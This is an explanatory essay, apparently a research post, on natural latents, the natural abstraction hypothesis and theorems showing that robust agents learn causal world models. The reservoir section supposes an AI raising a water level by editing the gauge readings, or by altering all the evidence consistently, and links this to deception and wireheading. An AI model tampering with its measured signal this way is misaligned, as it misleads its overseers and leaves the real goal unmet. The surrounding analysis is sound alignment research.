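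3. **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that people sometimes conflate the claim that minds converge with the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of what they converge on. They call the first the universality hypothesis and divide it further, using a rotating gear as an example:

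- Most minds draw on the same small pool of information. They might track the gear's speed or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.
- The pool consists of roughly separate concepts. Minds track speed and temperature, not arbitrary weighted sums of the two.
- Any general-purpose mind can learn any of these concepts. Someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples.
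- Humans and machine-learning models are both among the minds that do this.

In 2023, no theorem implied any version of universality. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 translation theorem gives conditions under which two agents' concepts must carry the same information, but it doesn't prove that agents will use concepts that meet those conditions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also leaves open what counts as "the same" concept. Chan and his coauthors note that information theory ignores how a mind represents information. If one mind stores a number and another stores an encrypted version of it, both have the same information, but the encrypted version may be useless for most purposes. Two minds can also represent a variable in the same way and still expect different results when someone changes it.

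### Alice believes in copying and Bob in a common source

Suppose Alice and Bob have watched the laptop file X1 and the server file X2 for years. The files always hold the same fair bit. Alice believes the laptop backs up to the server, and Bob believes both files come from a common source, C.

Alice and Bob each have a natural latent with no error. Alice's is the bit on the laptop, and Bob's is the bit in C. The latents translate perfectly because the two bits always match. But Alice is certain that overwriting the laptop file with a 1 will put a 1 on the server, while Bob gives this a probability of 1/2.

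More observation will never settle the matter, but an experiment quickly would. Suppose we flip a coin each evening, write the result to the laptop, and check the server in the morning. A single mismatch proves Alice wrong. Each match doubles the odds in her favour, so ten matches in a row multiply them by 1,024.

The translation theorem allows this disagreement because of the premise that Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables:

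P(X1, X2 | Alice's model) = P(X1, X2 | Bob's model)

This is one equation about the undisturbed system. To rule out the disagreement, we would need a similar equation for each intervention i that we care about:

P(X1, X2 | do(i), Alice's model) = P(X1, X2 | do(i), Bob's model)

If these equations hold, Alice and Bob also agree about any mixture of the regimes, which is the setting of *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*. We can then apply the translation theorem to the mixture. If, under the mixture, Alice's latent is natural and Bob's makes the parts independent, a single translation works in every regime.

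Wentworth and Lorell open their paper with a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same falsifiable predictions. Alice and Bob's disagreement is more ordinary, because they predict different results for an experiment that anyone with access to the laptop could run.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an informal version of the argument that makes a stronger assumption than the formal theorem. In it, Alice and Bob find that their odds are roughly the same whenever they try to turn a disagreement into a bet. If those bets include ones about what will happen after someone overwrites the laptop file, the two agents described here don't meet this assumption. The formal theorem requires agreement only about the chosen parts.

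This suggests two versions of the hypothesis. On the weak version, minds in the same environment converge on the same information, so we can calculate one mind's variables from another's as long as nobody disturbs the system. On the strong version, they converge on variables that have the same effects when someone sets them. The strong version has to specify which interventions it covers, because Alice and Bob already agree about the effects of some. For example, both expect that overwriting the server file will leave the laptop file unchanged.

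Everyday experience gives some support to the strong version, because real minds also see systems being disturbed. People edit files, servers fail and backups run late, and a mind that predicts all of these events well has seen many accidental experiments. But such experiments can mislead. If the laptop's owner edits the file only when the common source is about to change, the server will seem to follow the laptop.

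### Asking an AI to raise a quantity

Natural latents are partly meant to help people tell AI systems what they want. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the "pointers problem": people care about things like friends and trees, which are variables in their own models of the world, so an AI system needs matching variables before it can pursue the same goals.

Wentworth is optimistic that such variables exist. In a comment on *The natural abstraction hypothesis*, he gives a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less sure whether human values themselves are natural abstractions.

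Suppose the manager of a reservoir asks an AI system to raise the water level. A gauge records the level every minute, and the parts are the morning readings and the evening readings. The system has an internal variable that is natural over these parts and matches the manager's concept of the water level almost perfectly. However, the variable could represent either the level or the record of it. As with the earlier sensor, the two carry nearly the same information but have different effects.

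If the system tries to make its variable high, it might let in more water or edit the readings. Both actions count as success if we define the target only by the information it carries. Asking the system to predict the readings wouldn't reveal which target it had learned, because both targets lead to the same answers until someone tampers with the record.

Wentworth considered a similar distinction in a remark that Chan, Lang and Jenner quote. He was unsure whether a natural abstraction is a summary of the system, such as the average energy of the particles in one chunk of gas, or a latent variable that the summary estimates, such as the gas's temperature. He thought it was probably the latent variable, but that estimates are usually so precise that "the distinction doesn't matter much". That is true for prediction, but when an AI system can edit its own gauge, whether the reservoir fills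 depends on the distinction.

One remedy is to add more parts, such as photographs of the shoreline and the pressure on the dam. Editing only the gauge's readings would then make the parts disagree, so we could require all of them to show the new level. This works only if there is at least one part the system can't alter. A system that controlled everything the manager could observe could change all the evidence consistently without changing the water level. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raises this kind of concern, comparing the use of natural latents for alignment to the problems of deception and wireheading, in which a system tampers with the signal meant to measure its success.

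### Robustness depends on how errors spread

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to use natural latents. The first is that limited bandwidth favours compact summaries. Alice's bit and Bob's bit are equally compact and predict equally well, so this argument supports only the weak version.

The second is robustness. A natural latent contains everything that all the parts redundantly record, so if one input is missing, the others are enough to determine the latent. A mind that can't rely on any single input should therefore tend to track it.

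Missing inputs are different from corrupted ones, though. Suppose a fault overwrites the laptop file with a random bit. Bob expects the server to keep the original value, while Alice expects the random bit to spread to the server and replace the original there too. They agree that the files are perfectly redundant, but only Bob thinks this redundancy protects against the fault.

A mind that needs this kind of protection therefore has to learn how errors spread, which is causal knowledge. The need for robustness could support the strong version in this way, but Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't show that it does. Their redundancy condition concerns only the undisturbed system, and Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy it exactly.

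The experimental evidence is mixed even for the weak version of convergence. Chan and colleagues report that different image-recognition networks often learn similar features, and that we can often align their internal representations. But other studies found features that appeared in only one network, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently to new tasks. The BERT result shows that similar training doesn't guarantee similar behaviour in new conditions, but not that the models held different causal beliefs.

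### Ruthenis's objection

In a 2024 comment on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, the post about the million-bit channel, Thane Ruthenis argued that a theory of natural abstractions should include interventions from the start. He suggested that the Kullback–Leibler divergence might be the wrong way to compare distributions. In his view, minds want abstractions that make the world easier to predict because they want to control it, so two sets of abstractions are similar enough if they recommend the same policies. Likewise, two distributions are close if they describe worlds that call for similar policies.

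He concluded that the distance would have to take the do operator into account. As a rough model, he mentioned the structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the pairs of variables for which one causal diagram gives the wrong effect if another diagram is true. A diagram in which X1 causes X2 and one in which X2 causes X1 can fit the same data exactly, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be zero, but the SID is two, the largest possible for two variables.

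A distance based on policies would depend on what the agents can do and what they want. If Alice and Bob can only read the files, they will choose the same policies, so the distance between them is zero. If they can also write to the laptop and they care about the server, the distance is greater than zero. This dependence seems right for Ruthenis's purpose, but it means no single number measures how close two world models are.

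Another commenter in the same thread worried that several concepts might fit the same natural latent but "function very differently", which would leave people unable to specify the one they meant. Someone replied that the channel example shows something else, because its two agents have different latents. That is correct, but Alice and Bob's files are an example of the problem the commenter described.

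Wentworth and Lorell don't seem to have published a response to the point about interventions. The one reply in the thread that appears to come from them is about where the channel example came from. They may still accept the point, since Wentworth's 2019 posts required abstractions to answer questions about do() operations. But the later theory doesn't include that requirement, and nobody has shown that minds would converge on abstractions that satisfy it.

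### When robust agents must learn causes

The best support for the strong version comes from a theorem about agents that perform well after their environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. They then change the environment with local interventions, each of which applies a fixed rule to the value of a variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding 1 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. They also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random.

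The agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, for almost all environments, someone who knows its policies can work out the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If the regret is small, they can recover an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, though it may miss some weak causal relations.

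Suppose each agent is offered a bet on the server file that gains 1 if the file holds a 1 and loses 2 if it holds a 0. Accepting is worthwhile only if the probability of a 1 is above 2/3. The agents can't see either file, but they know which interventions we use and how often. If we overwrite the laptop file with a 1, Alice accepts the bet and Bob declines. If Bob's model is true, Alice loses 1/2 on average by accepting, and if Alice's is true, Bob misses a certain gain of 1, so they can't both have low regret.

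We can even calculate an agent's belief from the bets it accepts. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the server holding a 1 after we overwrite the laptop file with a 1. With probability q, we do this, and otherwise we set the server to 1 directly. The chance that the server holds a 1 is then

qp + (1 − q) = 1 − q(1 − p)

Bob's p is 1/2, so he accepts the bet until q reaches 2/3 and declines it after that. Someone who saw him switch at q = 2/3 could solve 1 − q(1 − p) = 2/3 and find that p = 1/2. Alice never switches, because her p is 1. In their proof, Richens and Everitt also look for the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

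They also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables and measured how the accuracy of the recovered models depended on regret.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's policies are good under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it can't observe.
- The environment's variables include all common causes and have finitely many values.
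- At least some changes to the environment change the best decision.
- The decision affects the payoff directly and doesn't change the environment.

The agent may know which intervention has occurred. This doesn't weaken the result, because adapting to an unknown intervention is harder and so requires at least the same knowledge.

"Almost all environments" excludes some special cases. For instance, a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average has no effect on the best decision, so the agent's policies can't reveal it. Perfect copying also requires some probabilities to be exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover Alice and Bob's files, though the bets cover them directly.

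The last assumption leaves out many real tasks, since most useful actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that it mainly simplified their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. In the follow-up's title, "mediation" means that the decision affects the payoff through the environment, and is unrelated to the mediation condition on natural latents.

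### How much of the gap this closes

If Alice and Bob both care about the server file and both make good decisions after someone overwrites the laptop file, they must agree about what the overwriting does. For agents like these, the strong version holds for the variables that affect what they care about.

The agreement may not extend further, because the theorem recovers only the causes of the agent's own payoff. Suppose the laptop backs up to the server, but Bob cares only about the laptop file. The server doesn't affect his payoff, so he can make perfect decisions under every intervention and still wrongly believe in a common source. Agents with different goals can therefore be fully robust and still disagree about the effects of setting a variable they share.

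The theorem also doesn't establish which concepts an agent uses. Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, which someone could extract by observing the agent's decisions under many interventions. The agent might not have an internal variable for the water level that people could find. Chan and colleagues' concern about how minds represent information applies here too. Two robust agents could also agree about every detailed intervention but summarise the details differently, as when one doctor thinks in terms of total cholesterol and another in terms of LDL and HDL.

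Finally, Richens and Everitt use the theorem to derive a limit on training. A learning method can reliably give good policies for all these interventions only if its training data determine the causal model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training produces robust agents. They illustrate the limit with a system that predicts a label from features that the label causes. As with the two files, ordinary data don't generally reveal which causes which, but unlabelled data from a changed environment can help. For example, if a change to the labels also changes the features, that is evidence that the labels cause the features.

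A model can learn more from prediction when its data include actions. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the model developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers changed that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution. Every move in the training data was an intervention on the board, so the model was trained on the effects of millions of actions, none of which it had chosen.
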